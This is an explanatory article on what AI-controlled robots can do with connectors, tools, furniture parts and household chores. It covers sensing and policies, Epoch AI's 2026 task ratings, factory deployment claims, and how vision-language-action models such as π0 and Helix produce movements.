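# Robot manipulation: what AI-driven robots can do with tools, parts and unfamiliar rooms, and when they are expected to do more

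## What robot manipulation involves

Robot manipulation is the use of a robot to change the position, shape or state of objects by physical contact. Examples include stacking boxes, wiping a board, tightening a nut and folding a shirt. Robots have done some of this work for decades in factories, where a welding or paint-spraying robot repeats the same motions on identical parts and engineers keep its surroundings from changing. In 2023 Google trained a large AI model, RT-2, to control a robot arm directly. The newsletter Understanding AI compares this step to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that preceded ChatGPT. Laboratories and start-up companies have since tried to build robots that can handle objects, tasks and places without being programmed for them. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* names manufacturing, eldercare, food production and housing among the fields where robots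 may be useful.

### Plugging in a cable

Every robot has sensors, which take readings of its surroundings and its own body, and actuators, such as motors, which produce movement. A control system uses the readings to determine what the robot does next. Plugging a cable into a socket uses all of these within seconds and is harder than it looks. Autodesk Research explains in *Safe Self-Supervised Learning of Insertion Skills in the Real World* that people feel how the plug sits between their fingers and adjust, often without seeing the socket.

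*ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that plugs in industrial connectors. The arm has six degrees of freedom, which are independent ways of moving, usually one per joint. An arm needs six to bring an object to any point within reach and turn it to any angle. The end effector, the general term for the gripper, hand or tool at the end of a robot arm, is a gripper with two fingers. The connectors fit only one way round, and the gap between plug and socket is a few hundredths of a millimetre.

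When a robot inserts a plug into a socket, a camera on its wrist shows roughly where the socket is. A sensor between the arm and gripper measures contact force, which is how hard the robot, or the object it holds, pushes against whatever it touches. Soft pads on the fingertips record how the plug presses into them, which shows how it sits in the grip.

All these readings go to the policy, the program that turns sensor readings, and in many robots a written instruction, into movements. Here the policy is a neural network. Each time it runs, it takes the two latest sets of readings and outputs sixteen small shifts of the gripper's target position. The robot carries out eight of them, and the network runs again on fresh readings. A faster program, the controller, drives the motors towards each target. It keeps the arm stiff sideways, so that the plug lines up exactly, and lets it give along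 the direction of insertion, so that the plug does not break the rim if the two collide.

A robot has to repeat this loop of sensing, deciding and moving quickly. It should ideally get new commands about 50 times a second, according to Understanding AI, but the smallest version of RT-2 produced about five, which made the arm jerky. Models from the company Physical Intelligence plan up to 50 movements at a time. This makes the motion smoother, but the robot also acts for longer on old sensor readings, which matters much more when it is pushing a plug into a socket than when its arm is moving through open air.

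Xing and colleagues trained their network on 100 recorded insertions for each of three connectors, performed by a fixed routine that was given the socket's exact position. The routine moved the plug forward until the force passed a threshold, which indicated contact. Still pressing, it slid the plug sideways towards the socket's position until the force fell, which indicated that the plug had reached the opening, and then pushed it to full depth. The network learned to copy these recordings, a method called imitation learning, and then had to insert the plugs using its sensors, without being given the socket's position.

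When a robot inserts a plug, its camera helps least once the plug makes contact. In *TacGooseBumps*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a robot put a USB plug into a power strip, and noted that the wrist camera's picture barely changes as the plug touches the faceplate, enters the socket and reaches the stop. The robot has to search sideways at the first stage, push at the second, and stop and let go at the third. Its typical mistakes were sliding past the opening, pressing after the plug was fully in, letting go too soon, and pressing on the faceplate until the plug twisted in its grip. Force readings can also mislead. The written instructions for an AI model doing a similar job in *Contact Harness* (2026) require it to check in every camera view that the tip of the connector is touching the socket, because a rise in force could equally come from the gripper's fingers.

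In tests by Xing and colleagues, the robot inserted the plug in 59% of attempts with the camera alone and in 98% with force and fingertip sensing added, at about 26 seconds per insertion. The tests used three connectors, with 50 attempts for each. All three had appeared in the training data, and the robot did not have to pick up the plug first, so the results cover only one step of a cable job under good conditions.

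### Scripted, teleoperated and autonomous robots

A scripted robot follows a fixed sequence of movements. A person controls a teleoperated robot from a distance. An autonomous robot acts without a fixed script and without a person controlling or correcting its movements. Some robots do not use AI. Stanford University gives remotely steered surgical robots and early robot vacuum cleaners as examples.

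Autonomy also doesn't require a neural network behind every movement. In *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents assembled a program for plugging in USB-C cables from ready-made modules. The robot touches the port and then tries points on a grid covering one square centimetre. It accepts a point if the plug advances more than 3 millimetres under a push of less than 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, and it counts the plug as inserted at a depth of more than 6 millimetres under 30 newtons. Every rule is explicit, but the robot's path varies between attempts because it depends on the force sensor's readings.

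People teleoperate robots to get work done and to record training data. According to Understanding AI, workers steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months to collect data for RT-2. Teleoperation takes skill and good equipment. In *PACE* (2026), operators who could not feel the contact force through their controls succeeded in fewer than 30% of attempts to insert a key, a three-pin plug, a USB plug or an Ethernet plug.

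A single robot can switch between working autonomously and being controlled by a person. NEO, a home robot that the Californian company 1X offers for $20,000, can do simple tasks on its own, such as opening a door. For harder chores, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The news site DigiconAsia reports that in a demonstration video, NEO needed human control even to pick up a water bottle.

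A video rarely shows whether a robot is acting on its own or copying a human operator, and smooth movement doesn't prove that it is acting on its own. Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids (robots with a head, torso and two arms, on legs or on wheels), claims that its machines copy an operator's punches, somersaults and finger movements with a delay of 80 to 100 milliseconds. The company has not disclosed how it measured this, according to UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian* (2026).

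A suspicion that someone is secretly steering a robot can be as hard to confirm as a claim that the robot is autonomous. In May 2026 the American company Figure streamed its humanoids sorting parcels for days. According to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026), many viewers commented that somebody must be steering them in secret. Some took a robot's hand gestures as evidence. In Bloomberg's *Robotics CEO vows no intervention in humanoids’ viral trial run* (2026), Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, denied any teleoperation and said the robot was moving its left hand out of the way when it turned for parcels, but nobody could settle the matter from the footage.

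Makers could remove some of the doubt by labelling their videos, but most do not. Token Runner, a small outlet, looked at ten videos from six makers on 28 October 2026 for *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026). Three, all from Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous. One had a partial label, five had none, and the outlet could not check the tenth. Even a clear label is only the maker's own claim. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said most humanoids "are being teleoperated" or follow very specific paths, according to an AFP-Jiji report cited in Humanoid Guide's *Robotics Summit Report Flags Humanoid Teleoperation Limits*.

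A robot's human shape adds to the confusion about what it can do. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that people who watch a humanoid dance assume it can do everything else a dancing person can.

### Tools, parts and unfamiliar rooms

Picking up a box takes much less precision than inserting a plug. The robot has to find the box, grip it and lift it. An error of a centimetre usually does no harm, and the main contact to manage is between the gripper and the box. Three harder abilities matter most for what robots may be able to do in future.

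Using a tool means moving a held object so that it acts on something else. The important contact is at the far end of the tool, where the robot usually has no sensor, and the robot has to keep the pressure right for the whole stroke. *TACTIC* (2026) uses an eraser to separate two of the difficulties. Wiping a chalk line off a flat board mainly tests pressure, while wiping one off a curved vase also depends on how the gripper holds the eraser, because the grip determines which part of the eraser touches the surface. If the eraser slips in the grip, the same arm movement wipes a different spot.

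Assembling parts means joining them so that they stay together in a set arrangement. It involves tight fits, contacts the robot cannot see, and steps that must be done in the right order. Li and colleagues tested this with a twist-lock light bulb. The robot had to line up two pins with two slots, push the bulb in against a spring, turn it and let go. A bulb that was pushed in but not turned popped out again. With an ordinary pressure sensor on one finger, the robot fitted 15 of 25 bulbs. When the researchers covered the same sensor with a sheet of small rubber domes, so that its readings also reflected sideways forces, the robot fitted 24.

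Adapting to an unfamiliar room means doing a task in a place whose layout, furniture and objects were absent from the robot's training data. The robot has to find things, choose where to stand and reach past obstacles that nobody described to it. Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of variation. In fixed automation, objects and starting positions are identical every time. In variational automation, a robot repeats one task in a workspace it knows, but the objects differ in shape and position, as in parcel sorting. Generalist robotics covers many tasks in many homes. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* compares the general problem to crossing a messy bedroom in the dark with a bowl of soup. Hanging a shelf in a stranger's flat would require a robot to use tools, handle parts and adapt to an unfamiliar room.

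### Arms, wheels and legs

A fixed arm is bolted to one spot, and a conveyor or a person brings the work to it. Because the base never moves, the arm can be very precise. The one Xing and colleagues used returns to the same point to within 0.03 millimetres. Fixed arms suit welding, assembly and other tasks done in one place.

A robot with arms on a wheeled base can move to where the work is. It stays upright without having to balance, which suits warehouses, shops and hospitals with level floors. However, it can't climb stairs, and it has to work out exactly where its base has stopped before it can do precise work. Some of these robots also have a head and torso, and makers sell them as humanoids. One example, mentioned by UA.NEWS, is the Kargo50, a cargo carrier from the Chinese company JAKA.

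The argument for legged humanoids is that people built stairs, doorways and tools around the human body, so a robot of that shape should fit in anywhere. Stanford University accepts this for daily life but judges other kinds of robot more effective at handling materials and repetitive assembly. It also lists drawbacks: average selling prices as high as $200,000 in 2024, limited battery life and unresolved questions about safety. Rodney Brooks, a veteran roboticist, advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot because it may fall. In late 2025, according to Scientific American, Agility's Digit was carrying containers in warehouses, Figure's robots were working on assembly lines, and the Walker S2 from the Chinese company UBTECH was moving loads in factories and changing its own battery. Unitree's humanoids were used mostly for research and demonstrations.

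### Success rate, interventions and cycle time

The success rate is the share of attempts that meet a stated criterion, and the criterion can be lenient. For USB-C insertion, *TACTIC* counts an attempt as a success when the plug is in the correct position, even if the robot has not pushed it all the way in. In the example report from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to testing robots, a robot succeeds if an energy bar ends up on a tray, even if the robot bumps into other things on the way.

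A robot's success rate depends as much on what counts as one attempt as on what counts as success. Chen and colleagues' robot succeeded in 121 of 130 USB-C insertions, or 93%. When they told it to fill seven ports in ascending order, it made 32 of 35 insertions but completed only two of five runs. In descending order it again made 32 of 35 insertions but completed four of five runs, because all three failures fell in one run.

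An intervention is any time a person steps in, whether by taking over the controls, moving an object or restarting the robot. Adcock claimed about 50 hours without one for the Figure livestream. Such a claim needs to define what counts as an intervention, for example whether an engineer freeing a stuck parcel does.

Cycle time is the time it takes to complete a task once. During the same livestream, a man sorted parcels against Figure's robots for ten hours and won narrowly, at 2.79 seconds a parcel to the robots' 2.83, by Figure's own count as reported in ForkLog's *Figure AI's robots defeated by human in parcel sorting contest* (2026). Success rate divided by cycle time gives throughput, the measure that matters to a factory. At 93% and about 30 seconds an insertion, the USB-C robot would plug in roughly 110 cables an hour. Chen and colleagues put the industry standard at 500 units an hour,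 or about seven seconds each.

### Four views of how general skill will arrive

Researchers and companies disagree about what will turn robots like these into generally skilled ones. Some think that training general models on enough data will produce physical skill, much as it produced skill with language. Others argue that robots won't be able to do fine work until they have a sense of touch and better hands. A third group expects robots to spread one task at a time, as engineers make them reliable enough at each job to pay for themselves. A fourth view is that AI systems able to do research will speed up robotics, bringing general physical skill sooner than the field's past progress would suggest.

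## What robots can do with tools, parts and household objects

In early 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, surveyed what robots can do. It left out robots that follow a script or are controlled by a human operator, which excludes most of the industrial robots in use. It chose 14 tasks, 11 of them involving manipulation, and judged each by the robot that did it best, whatever the robot's shape.

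Epoch picked tasks that matter economically, that use skills likely to be useful elsewhere, and that companies or laboratories had demonstrated often enough to assess. For each one it looked at the success rate, the speed compared with a person, the cost, and transfer, which means success with objects, places, tasks or robots that were absent from the training data. It then placed the task in one of five stages:

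- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots have shown most of the required abilities in controlled settings, with reasonable reliability.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, but in a limited area or scope.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, with proven economic value, and meet the field's standards for safety and quality.

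| Task | Stage | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick items of varying fragility and weight | Production deployment | Robots such as Amazon's Vulcan do this in real warehouses; roboticists put reliability above 99% |
| Sort parcels on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Figure's robot claimed 95% accuracy over an hour but took about four times as long as a worker; no known deployment |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Robots fold simple items well, and DYNA folds towels commercially, but no robot does the full range of clothes for customers |
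| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Physical Intelligence showed every part of the job, by its own account also in unfamiliar homes, but the robot often fails at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots plug connectors into ports that are easy to reach; none had tried the whole job in a cramped case |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots handled keys, earphones and shoelaces, typically three to five times slower than people, with no evidence of transfer |
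| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | One robot did the whole job but spilled water and poured it on leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Different robots loaded dishwashers and wiped surfaces; none cleaned a whole kitchen |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had lifted a bag out of an indoor bin or closed it |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot held planks in position while a person did the screwing |
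| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Robots grilled meat and made a sandwich; none had made pasta or a salad, or learned new recipes from a few examples |

These ratings depend heavily on how Epoch AI defined each task. To count as assembling IKEA furniture, a robot must build a model it did not train on, take no more than four times as long as an average person, and produce something sturdy enough for normal use. The picking task requires more than 99% reliability, but the warehouse can stay the same from day to day. The stages also measure different things, since a task moves from early research to "validated in lab" when robots become more skilled, but reaches pilot deployment only when somebody puts a robot to work.

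Most of the manipulation results came from robot foundation models, which developers train on broad data from many tasks and then fine-tune with further training on examples of a particular task. Epoch considers transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations showed a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting. It considers speed less of a problem. Robots typically took three to ten times as long as people, but they can make up for much of that by working 20 hours a day.

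### Assembling a chair

In July 2026, a few months after the survey, Ma, Yang and colleagues had a robot build a full-size IKEA IVAR chair (*FurnitureVLA*, 2026). The robot had two arms mounted at a table, each with a two-fingered gripper. The researchers put magnets in the screw holes, so the robot had to line up the parts but not screw them together.

The parts start on the table within 3 centimetres and 5 degrees of set positions. The robot builds the chair in seven steps:

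1. In each of the first four steps, it picks up one rail, lines it up with a side frame, pushes until the magnets catch, lets go and draws its arm back.
2. In the fifth step, both arms lift the second side frame and attach it to the rails. Several magnets have to line up at once, which makes this the hardest step.
3. In the sixth step, both arms lift the half-built chair and turn it upright.
4. In the seventh step, the robot picks up the seat panel and attaches it.

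A part that is 1 centimetre off can still snap into place, but at 1.5 centimetres, or a tilt of 10 degrees, the parts fall apart.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot foundation model that takes images and a written instruction and outputs movements, controlled the arms. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA made by Physical Intelligence, on 100 recordings of a person building the same chair by teleoperation. They gave the model a separate instruction for each step.

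The robot also has to detect when a step is over, so the model outputs, along with its movements, a number that rises from 0 to 1 during the step. If a step consists of four motions, the number rises steadily by 0.25 during each one. Once it has stayed above 0.95 for long enough to rule out a stray reading, the system moves on to the next instruction. The researchers placed the end of each step after the arm had let go and pulled back, because small errors matter less when the arm isn't touching anything. With a simpler signal that had one fixed value per step, the robot never finished a piece of furniture in simulation. It got stuck because a rail that is almost attached looks much like one that is attached.

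The real robot finished the chair in 40% of 15 runs. It attached the first rail in 80% of them, then failed in a few more runs at almost every later step. When the researchers tested each step separately, starting from a correct partial assembly, success ranged from 67% to 87%, so no single step accounts for the failures. The whole sequence takes about 1,550 movement commands at ten per second, or roughly two and a half minutes.

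In simulation, the same method completed the chair in 56% of runs, a KALLAX shelf in 85% and a small LACK table in 98%. Without fine-tuning, π0.5 completed none of them. The robot had trained on every item it built, so the tests don't show whether it could build furniture it had not seen.

Other researchers use less learning and more planning. According to Ma and colleagues, early furniture robots relied on hand-engineered vision and motion planning. *Fabrica* (2025) combines planning with learning so that two arms can assemble objects with several parts.

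### Tight gaps, flexible cables and hidden contact

Magnets that tolerate an error of a centimetre make assembly much easier. The industrial connectors that Xing and colleagues' robot plugged in allowed hundreds of times less error. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) explains how a tool adds to the difficulty. Their robot, at Physical Intelligence, used an electric screwdriver to drive a screw with a 3-millimetre thread. The tip was 10 centimetres from the gripper, so turning the gripper by one degree moved the tip by about 1.7 millimetres. The screw did not always stand upright, and the camera with the best view of it was on the other arm.

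Cables are hard for robots to handle because they bend. Unlike a rigid plug, a cable can twist or sag, so its end may not be where the gripper's position suggests. Intrinsic's *About the challenge* describes a 2026 contest in which teams trained AI models in simulation to insert cables, and the finalists then ran their models on a real robot. It gives the physics of flexible cables as one reason the task is difficult.

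A common fix is to hold the cable in more places and measure where its end is. In Agile Robots' *robotik challenge 2025 the solution behind the award*, two arms grip the ends of a cable and guide them through holders. A camera then finds the position and angle of the metal piece at the cable's end, and the robot corrects both before inserting it. A force sensor helps the robot reduce friction during insertion.

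Cameras often cannot see the point of contact, and in a large assembly the parts also hide one another. When Ma and colleagues removed the camera behind their simulated furniture, the average success rate fell from 80% to 47%. Even a small error during contact can disrupt the task. According to Xu and colleagues, a slight tilt or a hesitant push makes an Ethernet plug catch on the housing around the port.

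Force control, in which the robot regulates how hard it pushes, deals with some of this and suits the kind of press-and-slide search that Xing and colleagues' recording routine used. The manual for the G2, a humanoid from the Chinese company AgiBot, lists searching for a hole and inserting a part as built-in functions. Each arm has seven joints, each with a torque sensor, so the robot can work out the forces on the arm without its cameras.

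A newer method is to train a second network to correct the robot's movements. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned a VLA, π0.6, on one to ten hours of teleoperated recordings for each task. The fine-tuned model could do most of the task but often slowed down or failed in the last few seconds. They then froze the VLA and used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial with a score for the outcome, to teach a much smaller network to adjust its movements. A person decided when to hand control to the small network, could step in to correct it, and marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

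The small network learns to choose the next ten movements, *a*, so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

Q(*x*, *a*) − β‖*a* − *ã*‖²

Here *x* is a compact summary of what the VLA perceives, together with the position of the arm. Q is a second network's estimate of the future score if the robot makes these movements. Success counts for less the later it comes, so Q also rewards speed. The second term is a penalty, scaled by β, that grows as the small network departs from the VLA's own output, *ã*. Setting β to zero reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tried. Without the penalty, the robot had to search among all possible movements instead of improving ones that already nearly worked.

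The robot practiced each task for between 15 minutes and five hours. Its success rate on the final phase of the screw task rose from 20% to 65%. It could already plug in an Ethernet cable and a charger fairly reliably, and with practice it became about three times faster at the final phase. Half of its Ethernet insertions were faster than any the human operators recorded. When the plug caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no operator had done.

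These results come from 50 attempts per task, each starting just before the final phase. Success rates were lower over the whole task because the robot also made mistakes while picking things up. It practised on the same tasks it was tested on, and a person had to watch the training. *eRLT* (October 2026) applies a similar method to plugging in a USB connector and a ribbon cable on a motherboard.

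### Connectors, memory cards and tablets in factories

The highest success rates come from factories, and the companies that make or use the robots report them.

In December 2025 the Chinese battery maker CATL announced that humanoids called Xiao Mo were working in its plant in Luoyang. According to Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*, they plug high-voltage test connectors into finished battery packs. The robot's developer, Spirit AI, is a start-up backed by CATL's founder. Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing* reports a success rate above 99% at the speed of experienced workers, on lines that produce several battery models. Pandaily's *World's First* adds that the robot runs a VLA, adjusts to variations in the incoming parts and handles flexible wiring. It puts daily output at three times that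 of manual labour, which would fit a robot working at a person's pace for many more hours. Neither outlet reports the robot plugging in a connector it has never handled, which would be a much bigger step than adjusting to a part that has shifted.

Two newer examples appeared at an industry fair in Shanghai in September 2026. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes a system from the company Flexiv that used cameras and force sensing to plug memory cards and cooling fans into running servers. A factory in Shanghai already uses the memory-card version. AgiBot showed its G2 robot inserting optical modules, the small units that connect data-centre equipment to fibre-optic cables. The article gives no success rate or speed for either robot, so it is unclear how well they do these jobs.

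In March, AgiBot (2026) claimed a success rate above 99% for its G2 robot in high-precision assembly at the car-parts maker Joyson Electronics, with cycle times as short as 12.97 seconds. At a plant of the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, G2 robots take tablets off a conveyor and insert them into test equipment. Yicai Global's *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* reports that they handled more than 17,000 tablets with a success rate of 99.99%, which would mean about two failures. AgiBot's own account of the line, carried by the news agency AAP, gives a cycle time of 19 to 20 seconds and a throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour. One robot handling one tablet at a time would manage only about 190 an hour, so the higher figure presumably covers several robots or overlapping operations.

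It is less clear how much of this carries over to new parts. AgiBot says the G2 can switch between products without custom tooling, but according to CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026), it needs up to four hours of retraining when the line changes. That is quick by factory standards, but the robot still has to learn each new product before working on it, which households usually can't arrange.

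### Household tools and the Robot Olympics

Benjie Holson proposed the "Robot Olympics", a set of household robot tasks that he thought existing methods could not do. They fall into five categories, each with bronze, silver and gold versions. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 for them, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. The tasks are a better test of general skill than most demonstrations because somebody outside the company chose them.

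Several of the tasks needed tools. The robot picked up a key and used it, spread peanut butter with a knife, cleaned a window with a spray bottle and paper towels, and scrubbed a greasy pan with a sponge. It also turned a sock inside out and went through a self-closing door. The company claimed "initial solutions" to the gold task in three categories and the silver task in the other two. The robot missed gold in those two because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve and because it could peel an orange only with a metal tool that the rules did not allow.

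A robot can win a medal in this contest without being reliable. On average, this one succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. Epoch AI estimated that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. Epoch also noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on those locks.

Physical Intelligence also gave the same kind of fine-tuning to an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through on average. A few hours of recordings were not enough without the earlier training on other robot tasks. The comparison doesn't show whether the robot could use a different key or pan without more recordings.

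Holson had expected that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass would need force sensing, and that handling a key or a sock would need a hand with many fingers. In Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he says he was wrong, since the robot did these tasks with only cameras and simple pincer grippers.

### Results that would change a rating

Epoch AI's rating for assembling IKEA furniture is the one that newer results would most plausibly change. Epoch placed the task in the early research stage because robots had shown only fragments of it, and using tools and handling varied parts remained unproven. Ma and colleagues' robot has since put rails, frames and a seat panel together in the right order, and Physical Intelligence's robot has driven a screw with an electric screwdriver. Both worked under severe constraints, which fits Epoch's definition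 of the next stage, "significant limits in lab". The argument against changing the rating is that no robot has combined the two skills, and Ma and colleagues call tool use an open challenge that needs much higher precision. Raising the rating by one stage seems fair, but no more, because Ma and colleagues' robot built a chair it had trained on and failed more often than it succeeded.

The rating for connecting cables inside a PC should not change. *eRLT* brings research closer to this task by having a robot handle a flexible cable on a motherboard, and Flexiv's robot works with memory cards inside servers. But memory cards are rigid, and Epoch's task requires a robot to connect at least three types of cable inside a cramped case and leave the computer working.

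Small-object insertion is harder to judge. If the factory figures are correct, the objection that such robots are slow and unreliable no longer holds. But Epoch asks for objects that the robot did not train on, such as a different key for a different lock, and none of the factory reports describes such a test.

In a May 2026 livestream, Figure's robots nearly matched a human parcel sorter, by the company's own count. Epoch had measured them at about a quarter of a worker's speed, so that part of its assessment is out of date. Epoch had withheld the next stage in its assessment because it knew of no real-world deployment, and a livestream run by the manufacturer doesn't establish one.

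## The view that general models trained on enough data will suffice

Most of the robots that Epoch AI rated ran a general model fine-tuned for one task in one setting. Physical Intelligence, Figure, Google DeepMind and the start-up Generalist expect performance to depend more on the general model and less on the fine-tuning, until one model trained on broad data outperforms the specialized ones. They cite language models as the precedent. Generalist (2026) recalls that in the early 2020s, product managers at AI companies thought every small application would need its own model, and overlooked how much a model gains from training on everything together.

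*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), the paper on Physical Intelligence's model of that name, argues that the same should hold for robots. A model that recognises birds in photographs is probably easier to make by training on many kinds of captioned image and then specialising than by training on birds alone. Likewise, a general robot model can learn from other tasks, other robots and the web, so a shortage of recordings of any one job matters less. Varied recordings also include mistakes and recoveries. Polished recordings rarely do, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn what to do after a mistake.

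The companies disagree about where the general skill will come from. Figure's *Helix* relies most on what vision-language models have learned from the internet, and predicts that people will teach robots new skills by talking to them. Generalist calls vision-language training a "crutch" for companies that lack robot data, and trained about 99% of the parameters of its GEN-1 model from scratch on physical interaction data. Physical Intelligence is somewhere in between. In its paper *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues write that robots will need "more than just scale" and that the mixture of training data matters. Google DeepMind wants its models to run on other companies' robots, as the "Android" of robotics, according to the publication Understanding Robots.

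If these companies are right, better general models should improve many skills at once. Generalist expects each new generation to master a new set of harder tasks, as happened from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### Inside a vision-language-action model

RT-2 established the basic design in 2023. Google took a model already trained on images and text and trained it further on recordings of robots. The model produced movements as it did text, as a sequence of tokens, the small units that a language model reads and writes. Training on web and robot data together helped such models cope with new objects and backgrounds. But producing tokens one at a time is slow, which made RT-2's arm move jerkily.

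Black and colleagues designed π0 to keep the web knowledge and produce movements faster. It has three main stages:

1. **Inputs become tokens.** The model takes two or three camera images, a written instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints. Encoders convert all of these into tokens, which at this stage are lists of numbers of equal length. Each image yields a series of tokens, one for each small patch.
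2. **A backbone combines them.** The backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Like most language models it is a transformer, a network in which each token draws on information from the others at every layer. The word "plate" in the instruction can therefore combine with the patches that show a plate.
3. **An action head outputs movements.** A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the "action expert", uses what the backbone has computed. It outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive movements, which at the model's top rate of 50 a second covers one second.

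The later model π0.5 instead writes the joint angles as text. According to the documentation of mstar, a Stanford software library, the software scales each reading to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 256 equal bins and passes on the number of the reading's bin, so a scaled reading of 0.25 becomes 160.

π0.5 also adds a step between the instruction and the movements. Given "put away the dishes", the model first writes a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then computes movements from the subtask and the camera images, without using the original instruction again. This lets it learn the two halves from different sources. Recordings of other robots, including ones bolted to a table, can teach it how to pick things up. For the choice of subtask, Physical Intelligence also had people direct a robot through a chore in words, one step at a time.

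### How noise becomes a movement

A task can often be done in several ways, and an action head has to handle this. If half the people in the recordings steered the gripper around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that outputs its single best guess will output the average path, which runs into the cup.

π0 avoids this with flow matching, a method that also serves for generating images. The network learns to turn random numbers into a movement through a series of small corrections. For each training example, the software takes a recorded chunk of movements *A*, a chunk of random numbers ε, and a number τ between 0 and 1. It mixes the first two:

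*x* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network *v* receives the mixture, τ and the robot's observation *o*, which covers the images, the instruction and the joint angles. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small on average:

‖*v*(*x*, τ, *o*) − (*A* − ε)‖²

The network therefore learns the direction that leads from the noise to the movement. On a real robot it starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps:

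*x* ← *x* + 0.1 × *v*(*x*, τ, *o*)

After each step, τ rises by 0.1. Black and colleagues give the training target as ε − *A*, but their stepping rule goes from noise to movement, so it works only with *A* − ε.

For example, suppose a single movement is measured on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The person in the recording moved to 0.6, and the random number is −0.4. At τ = 0.3 the mixture is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the correct direction is 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1. If the network outputs 0.8, the squared error is 0.04, and training changes the network slightly to reduce it. Once the network has learned the right direction, it starts at −0.4, adds 0.1 at each of the ten steps and arrives at 0.6.

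Now suppose that the recordings contain both routes around the cup, −0.6 and 0.6, equally often. Starting from −0.4, a perfectly trained network first moves the value towards the middle, to about −0.2 after five steps, because it is hard to tell which route a value belongs to while it is still mostly noise. The value then moves back and ends at −0.6, on the left of the cup. A positive starting value ends at 0.6, so the robot always takes one of the two routes, not their average.

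The real model does this for all 50 movements and every joint at once. It stays fast because the backbone processes the images and the instruction once, and only the small action expert runs ten times.

π0.5 combines this with the older method. For the first 280,000 training steps, it learns movements as compressed text tokens, much as RT-2 did, because that makes training much faster. Physical Intelligence then adds the action expert and trains the two together for another 80,000 steps, so that the finished model can produce its movements by flow matching.

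### Helix's fast and slow layers

Large models have more general knowledge than small ones but take longer to run. π0 handles this tradeoff by planning a whole chunk of actions at a time, while Figure splits its Helix model into two layers that run at different rates.

The slow layer is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs seven to nine times a second. It takes the camera image, the positions of the robot's wrists and fingers, and the instruction, and condenses what is relevant to the task into one list of numbers. The fast layer has 80 million parameters and issues 200 commands a second for the head, torso, arms and individual fingers, or about 25 for every update from the slow layer. It uses the newest camera images and the slow layer's latest list. If another robot moves while handing over a packet of biscuits, the fast layer can adjust the reach immediately, while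 the goal from the slow layer stays the same.

The slow layer's output is always a little out of date by the time the fast layer uses it. Figure built the same delay into the training data so that training would match use. It trained both layers together on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings, using ordinary regression, which trains the model to give a single best guess, instead of flow matching. The company claims that the robot could pick up thousands of household objects that were not in its training data.

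Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third layer underneath, which runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact for the whole body. Figure trained it in simulation to follow more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The fast layer above it now also controls the legs and takes readings from touch sensors in the fingertips and cameras in the palms. Figure says these sensors made it possible to pick single pills out of a box and push exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe. The company therefore credits new hardware for its finest manipulation, which is some evidence against the claim that more data is enough.

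### World-action models

A VLA starts from a model that has learned to connect images with words. Pictures and captions contain little about how things move, so the VLA has to learn how to turn instructions into motion from scarce robot data. World-action models start from a model that generates video, which has already learned from large amounts of footage how, for example, a scene changes when a hand opens a drawer. Developers then train it to output robot movements as well.

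NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* divides these models into three types. Some generate a video of the desired result and then work out which movements would produce it. Others generate video and movements together. The third type uses the video model's internal representation of the scene but saves time by not generating video while the robot is running. The article predicts that a hybrid of VLAs and world-action models will eventually win, but it calls the supposed advantages hypotheses because nobody has yet compared the two designs under matched conditions.

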